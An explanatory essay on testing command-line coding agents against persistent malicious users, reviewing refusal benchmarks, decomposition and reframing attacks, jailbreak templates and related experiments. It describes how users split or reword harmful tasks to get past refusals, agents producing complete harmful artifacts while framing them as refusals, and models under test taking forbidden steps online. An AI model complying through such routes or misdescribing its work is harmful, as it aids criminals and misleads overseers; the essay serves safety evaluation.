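# Auditing command-line AI agents with a persistent malicious user

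## Command-line agents and the user as adversary

A command-line agent, or CLI agent, is a language model that works through a computer's command line, the text window where a person types instructions. It reads and writes files and runs programs in a loop until it finishes a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples built for coding. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, use the same design.

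Command-line agents, like chatbots, refuse some requests. The usual test is to send a harmful request and see whether the model declines. But a person who wants the harmful thing can split the job up, describe it differently and try again after each refusal. Auditing an agent against a persistent malicious user means having a second AI system, the auditor agent, play that user, and recording whether and when the agent being tested complies. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) reports such an audit of eight models, all of which eventually complied.

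### One harmless task, from start to finish

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page in the Claude Code documentation, gives an example in which a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should.) The model doesn't have the test results yet, so it first requests a test run. The surrounding software runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests two files, the faulty code and its tests. It edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence and makes no further requests, so the loop ends.

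Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sorts this activity into three phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. The phases blend into each other and repeat until the job is complete. Running the tests, for example, served both to find the problem and to check the fix. The programmer never said which files to open or which command to run. The agent used each result to choose the next step, and a bigger job can chain dozens of steps this way.

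Every request the model makes to read, edit or run something is a tool call. A language model on its own only produces text; tools are functions it can call by writing a request in the right format. Claude Code has tools for handling files, searching, running commands, looking things up on the web and starting other agents to share the work. The tool for running commands is by far the broadest, since it can do anything the user could do from the same command line.

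The software that carries out these calls is the harness. It supplies the tools, enforces permissions and manages the context window, the text the model can take in at once. When a session outgrows the window, Claude Code's harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. An agent is therefore a model plus a harness, and a test result applies to that combination. Song and Qi tested in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenClaw and Google's Gemini-CLI, which they adapted to run models from several makers.

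The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard for connecting agents to other software, such as a customer database or a company's email. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). An application's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the application's functions to agents as tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

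In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a model without connections to outside tools suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is tedious for honest users, but it also means that malicious users have to carry out their plans themselves. An agent can do much of that work for them.

It can also do so with nobody watching. Song and Qi describe sessions that last for hours and run to hundreds of actions. Anthropic's developer kit sets no default limit on a session's steps or spending. OpenAI's Codex has a command, /goal, that keeps the agent working until the model judges that it has met the user's stated criterion. JDN's *Agents de code* explains, in an account of an OpenAI event in Paris in late October 2026, that the harness stores the goal outside the context window, so the goal survives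 any summarising. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes one Anthropic model coordinating more than 1,000 agents for eight days as they worked on a prototype operating system.

Anthropic counts each round trip between the model and its tools as a turn, so the repair of auth.ts took four turns, including the closing message. In an audit, a turn is one message from the user or auditor and everything the agent does in response. By that count, the whole repair took one turn. The trajectory is the full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls and the files it produced. Claude Code already saves much of this record in a plain text file on the user's machine.

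### The agents and models of late 2026

Mynavi News' *2026年注目のAIコーディングツールTOP5、総合1位はClaude Code* (2026) reports that the technology site Windows Report ranked coding tools on 17 November 2026, with Claude Code first and Codex second, ahead of Cursor, Google's Antigravity and GitHub Copilot. Not all of these are strictly command-line programs. Cursor is a code editor and Copilot began as a code-completion tool, but both now include agents that change code across a project.

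Gemini-CLI has lost much of its user base since Song and Qi used it. In *An important update*, Google's Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced that from 18 June 2026 the tool would no longer serve free users or subscribers to the Google AI Pro and Ultra plans, who were to move to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Companies with an enterprise licence and developers with a paid key kept their access.

The models inside these products change faster than the products do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, although Business Today notes that it still recommends the September model, Claude Opus 5.5, for everyday coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two newest models in Codex. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates their release to 17 November and lists three new Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between the 10th and the 18th.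 Song and Qi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and five open-source models. These are older than the models a user would find at the end of 2026, so their figures don't measure Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

### Refusal when the answer is a folder of files

When a chatbot refuses, its whole answer is a few sentences declining the request. An agent's answer to a task consists mostly of the scripts, documents and datasets it leaves behind, and its closing message can describe them inaccurately. An agent might write four of the five scripts that a harmful project needs, leave out the last one and finish with a paragraph of ethical objections. An auditor then has to decide whether that counts as a refusal.

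Song and Qi used a judge model, a language model that reads the record of a test and scores it, to decide whether each agent had refused. It marked two runs of GPT-5.2 as refusals, but the researchers checked both by hand and found that the agent had produced complete harmful artifacts, framed in safety language.

The refusal rate still depends on a yes-or-no verdict, since it is the share of tasks that a judge counts as refused under a stated procedure. Song and Qi also have a separate judge grade, from 0 to 100, how much the agent's work advanced the harmful task. Another judge breaks the trajectory into single activities and labels each one as harmful, benign but facilitating, or compliant with safety. One session can contain all three, because an agent works in steps and can partially comply by taking some and declining others. The "benign but facilitating" label covers steps such as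 setting up a database, which is harmless in itself but can serve a harmful purpose.

An agent can leave a task unfinished without refusing it. The model may lack the skill, the session may reach a spending cap, or the harness may block a tool call. Anthropic reports that when a call is blocked, Claude typically tries another approach or explains that it couldn't proceed. An agent complies if it takes up the task and does work that serves it, even if the result is poor. A tester who counted only finished projects as compliance would therefore mistake incompetence for good conduct.

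### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes an attacker and the attacker's means. Here the attacker is the user, who has an ordinary account, types requests into the normal interface, and hasn't stolen the model or tampered with it. They can read each reply and open each file before choosing the next message, and Song and Qi point out that real malicious users may spend hours or days on a project. A refusal sets such a user back by one message. The refusal may not even stay in the model's context, because each new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, although a memory feature can carry some notes across.

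The user also controls the agent's surroundings, including the project files, standing instructions and permission settings, which undermines safeguards that rely on the user's approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. This protects an honest user from unwanted changes, but a malicious user can approve the harmful action. The automatic mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, instead relies on a classifier, a program that reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Whatever its accuracy, this check doesn't depend on the user's good faith.

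Prompt injection is a different threat from a malicious user, though people often confuse the two. A third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. The user is then the victim, so asking the user for permission makes sense again.

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, writes that since July 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported cases of models under test taking steps that their makers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and got into websites, so far without major consequences. Song and Qi observe that most earlier automated auditing tools check for problems in the model itself, such as deception or self-preservation.

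Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, Opus 5, and is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Both results are valuable, but they show little about how the model would respond to a malicious user, because an agent could ignore every planted instruction, never exceed its orders, and still carry out a criminal's orders.

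Developers plan for malicious users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards also make Fable less useful by blocking some honest users, and Anthropic has been loosening them where it thinks it can. According to Business Today, the company says that Fable 5.2 produced around 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

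### Four ways of asking

Suppose a student is taking a course that forbids outside help. The student gives an agent a graded programming assignment, including the rules, and asks for a finished solution, but the agent declines. The student has made a direct request, which means giving the agent the whole task in one message, without retrying.

The student might then ask for one function, later for another, and finally for help joining them. This is called decomposition: splitting a task into smaller requests, each less plainly wrong than the whole. Coding agents routinely help with single functions, and splitting a job isn't suspicious in itself, since Claude Code normally breaks complex tasks into steps. But when the agent splits the task, its context includes the goal from the first step, whereas it may contain only the pieces if the student does the splitting.

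Or the student might present the same folder as a hobby project. This kind of reframing changes the task's description or stated purpose but not the task itself.

Persistence means continuing after a refusal and adapting each new attempt to the agent's response, rather than repeating the same message. A persistent student works out what prompted the objection and may then ask for a smaller piece of the task, describe the request differently, or do both.

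A tester who makes only the direct request stops at the agent's first refusal and records it. The student can keep trying for the rest of the evening, so one refusal may be weak evidence of what the agent will do for a persistent user.

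## What a single-request refusal test measures

In a single-request refusal test, the tester draws up a fixed list of harmful requests, runs the agent once on each, has a judge decide which runs were refusals, and reports the percentage refused. Researchers often publish their lists as benchmarks so that others can test different models on the same requests. The percentage depends heavily on which requests are listed and what the judge counts as a refusal, and published tests differ on both.

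### AgentHarm as a worked case

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for agents, ten in each of eleven categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has a detailed wording and a vaguer one, both with and without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 prompts. The paper assigns 264 of them to a public test set, but *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which reused that set for a test over several turns, reports 176, or 44 tasks in four wordings. The wordings change how hard a task is but don't disguise its purpose, so a result on 176 prompts covers only 44 different harms.

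The agent works with imitation tools, such as a search engine or email program, that return prepared text and send nothing outside the test. In one fraud task, the agent has to search, read a web page and send an email to order a forged document. A grading program checks whether the agent used all three tools, whether it used them in the right order, and whether it sent the email to the right address. A judge model decides only whether the email is about the forged document. Each task has its own checks, and an agent that passes some of them gets partial credit toward a harm score from 0 to 100%.

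A judge model determines separately whether the agent refused. It reads all the messages the agent wrote during the run, because some agents refuse only after several tool calls.

The first results are dated, since they cover models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of requests and had a harm score of 13.5%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%. A model can also get a low harm score because it uses its tools badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, often made up tool inputs, or called several tools at once when one needed another's result. Each task therefore has a harmless counterpart, which measures how well a model performs when it has little reason to refuse.

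The paper also reports results with a jailbreak template, a fixed block of text meant to get around refusals, placed in front of every request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless counterparts, so it was already capable of the work. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the instructions it is given.

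In all these runs the user sends one message and then waits. Andriushchenko and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations.

### OS-Harm, RedCode and RMCBench

OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues released in 2025, extends the single-instruction design to agents that operate a computer's applications. According to Talokar and colleagues, its tasks cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself, and an automated judge scores them. Only the deliberate misuse tasks involve a malicious user, so an average across all three would be hard to interpret as a refusal rate.

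*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had agents run real code in a Docker container, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine. A script then checked the outcome, such as whether a system file the agent was told to delete was still there. Each run counted as a rejection, a failed execution or a successful attack, so an agent that tried and failed was not recorded as having refused.

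This part of RedCode has 4,050 cases, made by presenting each of 1,350 pieces of risky code as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description. The agents generally rejected the summaries and descriptions less often than the code. Many of the cases have nothing to do with crime. Some contain ordinary programming mistakes, such as a badly chosen seed for a random-number generator, and agents seldom rejected those. An honest programmer could make the same mistakes, so a low rejection rate on this part of RedCode is weak evidence of an agent's willingness to help a criminal.

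A second part, with 160 requests for malicious software, is closer to the present subject. The requests take the form of an unfinished function with a description of what it should do. Guo and colleagues tested each model alone and then inside a simple agent:

| Model | Refusal rate, model alone | Refusal rate, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
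| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% | 1.3% |

The user sent only one request, but the agent version had a compiler, received the judge's score and response, and could revise its code over several rounds. A first refusal was therefore not necessarily final, which may account for some of the fall in GPT-3.5's refusal rate.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models without an agent harness. Its 473 prompts either describe a malicious program and ask for the code, or supply malicious code and ask the model to complete or translate it. On average, the models refused 28.71% of all prompts. They refused 40.36% of the prompts that described a program, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code.

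The wording of the descriptions also seemed to matter. The average refusal rate was 60.80% for prompts with an openly malicious keyword, such as the name of a type of attack, and 28.43% for prompts that described what the program does without such a word. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because Chen and colleagues sorted 182 prompts into two groups by whether they contained a keyword, and the groups also differ in the programs they describe. A third group combined keyword-free descriptions with jailbreak templates, and its refusal rate was 36.18%, higher than for the keyword-free prompts without templates. Guo and colleagues also found that some agents rejected code more often when a persuasive jailbreak phrase came before it, which suggests that a clumsy attempt to get around a refusal can itself reveal the user's intent.

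### Requests for software and requests for explanation

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025, including RedCode and RMCBench. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and refusal rates also vary widely. On AdvBench, from 2023, safety-trained models refused nearly all the plain requests. On CIRCLE, a 2025 collection of requests to run code that exhausts a computer's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. The requests in the two collections are so different that these rates don't show that models became less safe in those two years.

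None of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of agreement between independent raters on what counts as a refusal, so a reader can't tell how much a percentage would change if someone else did the judging. Some use scripts or their authors' own labels, and others use a judge model. Only MOCHA has multi-turn conversations, only RedCode and JAWS-Bench mainly test the model inside an agent, and no collection does both.

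Young and Moody also separate requests for working software from requests for explanation. A model that writes a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, gives the user a working tool, whereas someone who gets only an explanation of keyloggers must still write the program. In an unpublished benchmark by the same two researchers, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanation but fewer of the matching requests for software, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Other researchers can't yet check this result, and the wide range suggests that the gap depends heavily on the model.

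If the gap is real, the mix of requests on a list can change the refusal rate without any change in the model. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanation and 40% of requests for software. It would refuse 81% of a list that is three-quarters explanation and 54% of a list that is three-quarters software. Only 129 of AdvBench's 520 requests call for executable code, while RMCBench consists almost entirely of requests for code, so comparing refusal rates on these two lists partly compares two kinds of request.

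Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, tried to fix this by sorting 6,675 prompts from eight of the collections into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Five judge models from different companies labelled each prompt, and a label stood if at least three agreed. This produced 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests. The judges were unanimous on 76.9% of the prompts, and their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. An earlier panel, which Young and Moody say shared no judges with this one, had given the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels labelled.

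This is good evidence that language models sort the requests consistently, though people might sort them differently. The labels also apply only to the requests. Young and Moody didn't run any target model on the sorted prompts, so the collection doesn't show which models refuse. A tester can use it to report two refusal rates instead of one.

### What developers publish about their own agents

Developers report safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic gives malicious use of Claude Code its own section, separate from malicious use of agents that operate a computer. The news story *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 requests in a test of malicious coding. The model did worse in a separate test inside Claude Code, the product that people use, with requests for malware and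 for code to knock websites offline. The two tests may have used different requests, so running the model inside Claude Code may not explain the difference.

More recent figures come from *Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes that shares the product's name. In a Claude Code harness, Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94%. Sonnet 4.6 had a reminder attached to its file tools and Mythos Preview didn't, so the models alone may not account for the 16-point difference. For agents that operate a computer, the community post *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* lists refusal rates of 88.34% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.68% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

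A refusal rate should be read alongside the success rate on legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on refusals. The Claude Code test therefore includes harmless requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Mythos Preview refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded on fewer of the harmless and dual-use ones (92.75% versus 97.47%). Anthropic reports the same trade-off in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in the test's cybersecurity cases much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more requests that it should have accepted.

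Anthropic tests some behaviour over many turns. The Claude Opus 5 card introduces a multi-turn test on election integrity and describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8's. The contents page of another Anthropic card lists malicious use of Claude Code in the chapter on agents, and multi-turn testing in an earlier chapter with single-turn tests and user wellbeing. It doesn't show whether the Claude Code test ever sends a second message after a refusal. The Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 cards predate Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

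According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which attacker systems search for ways past the model's safeguards. This testing resembles a persistent user more closely if the attacker can send many messages and adapt them to the model's replies. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The refusal rate can therefore be higher for flagged users, and a tester with an ordinary account would measure only the rate for unflagged users.

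### What a high score establishes

A high refusal rate shows that plain requests from inexperienced users usually fail. This matters because some people with bad intentions will give up when an agent refuses. A low rate is even more informative, because if an agent complies with the first request, auditors can find the problem without testing it with a persistent user.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about how often plain malicious requests would succeed. If Anthropic's 150 malicious coding requests were a random sample of all such requests, 150 refusals would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. Researchers wrote the requests by hand rather than sampling them at random, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

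The procedure also leaves out retries. Suppose one agent always complies with the same 3 tasks in 100 and refuses the rest, while another has a 3% chance of complying with any task on any attempt. Each would refuse about 97% of tasks in a test with one run per task. But a user who sent the second agent the same request 20 times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. AgentHarm reports a small experiment with retries. With the jailbreak template and some randomness in the model's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average harm score was 65.1%. It rose to 79.7% when the researchers used the highest-scoring of five attempts at each task, with the same request each time.

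The test also misses decomposition, because a user who splits a task across several messages or sessions may never send anything that resembles an item on the list.

Tests that start with an empty folder also leave out workspace context. A real coding agent often starts among existing files, and a malicious user can choose those files. Of the thirteen collections, only JAWS-Bench, by Saha and colleagues (2025), includes tests with existing files. In Young and Moody's summary, agents accepted 61% of text-only attacks. When the folder already held a partly written malicious program, about 71% of attacks succeeded if the program was in a single file and 75% if it was spread over several. The tasks differ between the settings, so the files may not account for the whole increase, but the increase is consistent with the low refusal rate that Chen and colleagues found when a prompt included existing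 code.

Finally, a refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the resulting code is. In RedCode's malicious-software test, GPT-4 working as an agent refused only 11.3% of requests, and a judge model gave its code an accuracy score of 66.9%. Yet VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged just 5.6% of the results. RedCode concludes that the models' malware was still far less malicious than human-written malware. But antivirus programs partly look for malware they already know, so some of the unflagged code may also have been harmful.

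## Why refusing a whole task does not mean refusing its parts

Parts that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. A model can judge a request only from the request itself and whatever else is in its context. So a user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for them separately and assemble the result, and the model may never receive a request that it would refuse.

The idea that a harmful task can be split into innocent-looking parts is older than language models. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points to a version of it in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots obey a law against harming people, but several robots can together poison someone by each performing an act that looks innocent.

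Two collections of capabilities that are each safe can be unsafe when combined. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves this with a single rule: anyone who has both p₁ and p₂ can get q, the forbidden result. A person with only one of them can't reach q. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) concludes that checking the components of an AI system one at a time doesn't guarantee the safety of the system they form. Spera doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, and notes that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades.

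Spera also looked at 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which models used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such steps are common, but not how many harmful tasks split into harmless parts. Some harmful tasks probably can't be split this way, because one of their parts is plainly harmful by itself.

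### What Glukhov and colleagues prove

The 2023 paper treats a safety filter as a function that passes permitted text and replaces everything else, for example with a refusal. It presents two impossibility results about filters that judge the meaning of a text, and an attack that works even against a filter that makes no mistakes.

One impossibility result rests on Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. A filter that had to recognise every malicious program would need such an algorithm. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs.

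The other result concerns encoded text. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user specifies, that the filter can't tell which encodings the user can undo, and that the filter must reject the encoded form of anything it would reject in plain text. Any innocent-looking output could then be a forbidden one that has been encoded, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. The proof covers real, bounded outputs, but it depends on that last requirement, which is very strict. A provider that tolerates some risk could let through text that is unlikely to be encoded.

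In the attack the paper calls Mosaic Prompts, a malicious user splits a task across separate conversations. The paper's examples are malicious programs whose individual functions also have ordinary uses. The filter may classify each function correctly and still let all of them through, because it isn't given the other functions or the plan that connects them.

Decomposition requires a lot of the user, who must know both the plan and what to ask for. If the parts are as basic as the letters of a forbidden text, a user who can put them in order already has the text. Decomposition is most useful when the parts are hard to make and the plan is easy to find. A command-line agent may require less of the user because it can both write the parts and join them. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user might even get the plan from the model, although asking for it could reveal the user's purpose.

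If harm can build up over many permitted answers, it makes sense to measure how much each one contributes. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this by measuring what an attacker learns. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts 100 times as much because it leaves the attacker nearly sure of the answer.

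The test used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A small attacking model questioned a larger one, and a safety filter checked both the questions and the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak that kept rewriting its prompt. It also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral-7B on chemistry could easily be chance. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than carrying out a harmful project.

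The paper's main theorem shows that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers in separate conversations leak at most k × ε in total, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. When that term is zero, a provider that wants to guarantee a total limit over 100 questions can allow each answer to leak only a hundredth of that limit. The theorem gives an upper limit on leakage but doesn't show that an attacker would reach it.

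The guarantee also makes answers less useful to honest users. One mechanism in the paper returns the real answer with some probability and an empty one otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak ten times the allowance, the mechanism can return real answers only 10% of the time, so honest users get 10% of the usual value. A theorem also limits the value of any mechanism that gives this guarantee, and the limit is tightest for honest people whose questions resemble the forbidden ones. To apply any of this, a provider would need a list of forbidden questions and good estimates of what attackers already know. Both seem hard to get for the open-ended work of a coding agent.

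### Splitting a task between two models

A task with one plainly harmful part needs a different approach, because a well-trained model may refuse that part and do the rest. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless work to a capable model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy but malicious work to a weaker model that often accepts them.

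In their largest test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The test had 300 cases, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. These were the success rates:

| Model | Whole task at once | Same model does every part | Shares the task with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
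| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude 3 Opus contributed greatly to Llama 2 70B's success without writing anything malicious. "Safe" here means that each model fails when used alone, either because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. Opus and Llama fit that description much better than Mistral, which succeeded in about a quarter of cases without help.

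In the last row, where Opus handled every part, splitting the task achieved nothing because one part still openly asked for the flaw. On a second set of 130 hacking tasks, splitting the work within one model raised Claude 3 Haiku's success rate from 3.8% to 10.8%, but Opus stayed at about 1%. Splitting a task alone therefore doesn't get past every model's refusals, but these tests used fixed procedures, and a persistent user can change the split after each refusal.

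The result also assumes an attacker with limited skill. Someone who could write the flawed program unaided would gain nothing from either model. Jones and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic when the attacker wants to automate the work, or when the models can do things that people can't. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and both kinds have improved since. Better open models can take on harder malicious parts, but they also need less help from the other model.

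### Three explanations of the gap

These results show that an agent can contribute to a harmful project without misjudging any request. They don't show that this usually happens when an agent refuses a task and later does it. The agent may do the task later because its purpose is hidden, because a new description makes a visible purpose look acceptable, or because the agent is so far into a job that it goes on to the next step without weighing what the job is for.

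Some evidence favours the new description as the explanation. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares two prompts that ask for identical actions and differ only in the user's stated intent. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. The actions were visible in both prompts, so missing technical information can't explain the difference. But this single pair was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often changing the description gets a model to comply. Chen and colleagues found a lower refusal rate for prompts without an openly malicious keyword, which is weaker evidence for the same explanation.

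Reframing can also hide the purpose altogether. Song and Qi reviewed 30 of their neutrally worded tasks by hand and judged that 26 still conveyed the illegal intent, while 4 described steps that weren't explicitly illegal on their own. An agent that accepts one of the 26 has overlooked something in the request, but it is harder to say that about the other 4.

In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the secret objective of steering a user towards one of two products, by deception and pressure if necessary. In the direct condition, the model that answered the user read this objective in full. In the relayed condition, one model call turned the objective into a motivation and an emotional state. A second call rewrote the motivation to remove deceptive tactics, and a third answered the user. The third call received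 the product preference, but not the original objective or its source.

Li used 25 fictional choices, such as two language courses with different strengths. The profiles were mirrored, which means that each product in a pair took a turn as the secret target, so that a model's fixed liking for one of them would cancel out. Each condition produced 250 replies:

| Reply | Direct | Relayed |
|---|---|---|
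| Recommended the target | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| Recommended the other product | 30.4% | 6.4% |
| Made no overall choice | 54.8% | 67.6% |

The score is the share of replies that favour the target minus the share that oppose it. In the direct condition, where the model could read the manipulative objective, it leaned against the target, with a score of −0.156. In the relayed condition, where other calls passed on the preference, it leaned slightly towards the target, with a score of +0.196. The gap was 0.352, with a 95% interval of 0.256 to 0.448, and was positive in 22 of the 25 profiles.

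"Slightly" matters because about two-thirds of the relayed replies recommended neither product. About a third of the gap comes from more recommendations for the target, and the rest from fewer recommendations against it. The relayed version was also less objectionable because the second call had removed deceptive tactics. In the example Li prints in full, the relayed reply recommends the target but openly states its main drawback.

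The experiment was also limited to one model and harmless consumer choices. None of the 2,000 calls produced a refusal, so it doesn't show how a refusal breaks down. The people or models that classified the replies may have known which condition each came from. The two conditions also differed in their instructions, the number of calls and the intermediate text, and Li doesn't claim to know which difference mattered. Either a hidden purpose or a milder description could explain the result. The experiment does show that a model's response to an openly stated objective can be a poor guide to how a larger system containing the same model behaves.

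Cases with no malicious user support the third explanation. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) describes coding agents that cause unintended harm while completing a harmless task. These cases have no bad purpose to hide or redescribe, so the trouble must lie in how the agent does the work. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) examines coding sessions in which the harmful material came in as a way to improve a reported score and no single turn contained the whole objective. Either an agent absorbed in its job or a hidden purpose could explain that result.

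A cleaner test would keep the files and the requested work the same and change one thing at a time. Some agents would find a plain statement of the purpose in the folder, some would get a new description, and some would have to stop and state what the project is for before continuing. None of these studies does all of that. All three explanations are plausible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Reframing has the most direct support, but it is thin.

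### Whether helping with an ordinary part is a mistake

An agent that writes one ordinary function for a criminal may have done nothing wrong. Most people who ask for such a function are honest, and the agent can't tell from the request alone who isn't. If one request in 10,000 for a certain function comes from someone with a harmful project, refusing every request would turn away 9,999 honest people and only inconvenience the criminal, who could probably find the function elsewhere.

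Under Irregular's proposed rules for cybersecurity requests, experts rate how much of an attack the response would carry out, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for the same thing. A very strict rule would block many useful defensive requests. Jones and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. In their scheme, even a model that could only explain information well might help an attacker, but they think the benefits of some abilities could outweigh that risk.

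I think this objection is right about a chatbot that receives only one ordinary request, but it's weaker for a command-line agent, which can often read the whole project folder. Suppose the agent finds a file that is 500 times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in an honest one. With the figures above, the chance that the project is harmful rises from 0.01% to about 5%, so the user is still probably honest. A second, independent file of the same kind would raise it to about 96%. An agent that considers each file separately would miss this, just as a filter that checks each request separately misses the plan.

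Agents don't seem to make good use of such evidence. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 tasks that look like routine work such as debugging or maintenance. Each includes an unfinished file, and the only valid way to complete it serves a harmful objective. The agents could inspect the folder before completing the file. A judge model marked 82.9% of GLM-4.6's runs in Claude Code as harmful, and 73.63% of Qwen3-Coder's runs in the same harness.

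There are several reasons to be cautious about these rates. Feng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder to help select the tasks, which may have raised its score. They tested mostly open models, and some of their tasks hide instructions in outside material, which is closer to prompt injection than to a malicious user. The harness also made a large difference, but its effect varied by model. Kimi-K2's rate was 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, had rates of 78.3% and 50.0%. Access to the folder clearly isn't enough, but the success rate of attacks doesn't measure how many honest projects a more suspicious agent would interrupt.

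The user can also control what the agent sees by starting with an empty folder or filling it with innocent files, as Song and Qi let their auditor do in one version of their test. An agent that carries out part of a harmful task makes a mistake only if what it could see made a harmful purpose likely. Otherwise it acted reasonably, even though the user got what they wanted. A test that counts both cases as compliance measures the risk to the public correctly but overstates how often the agent judged poorly.

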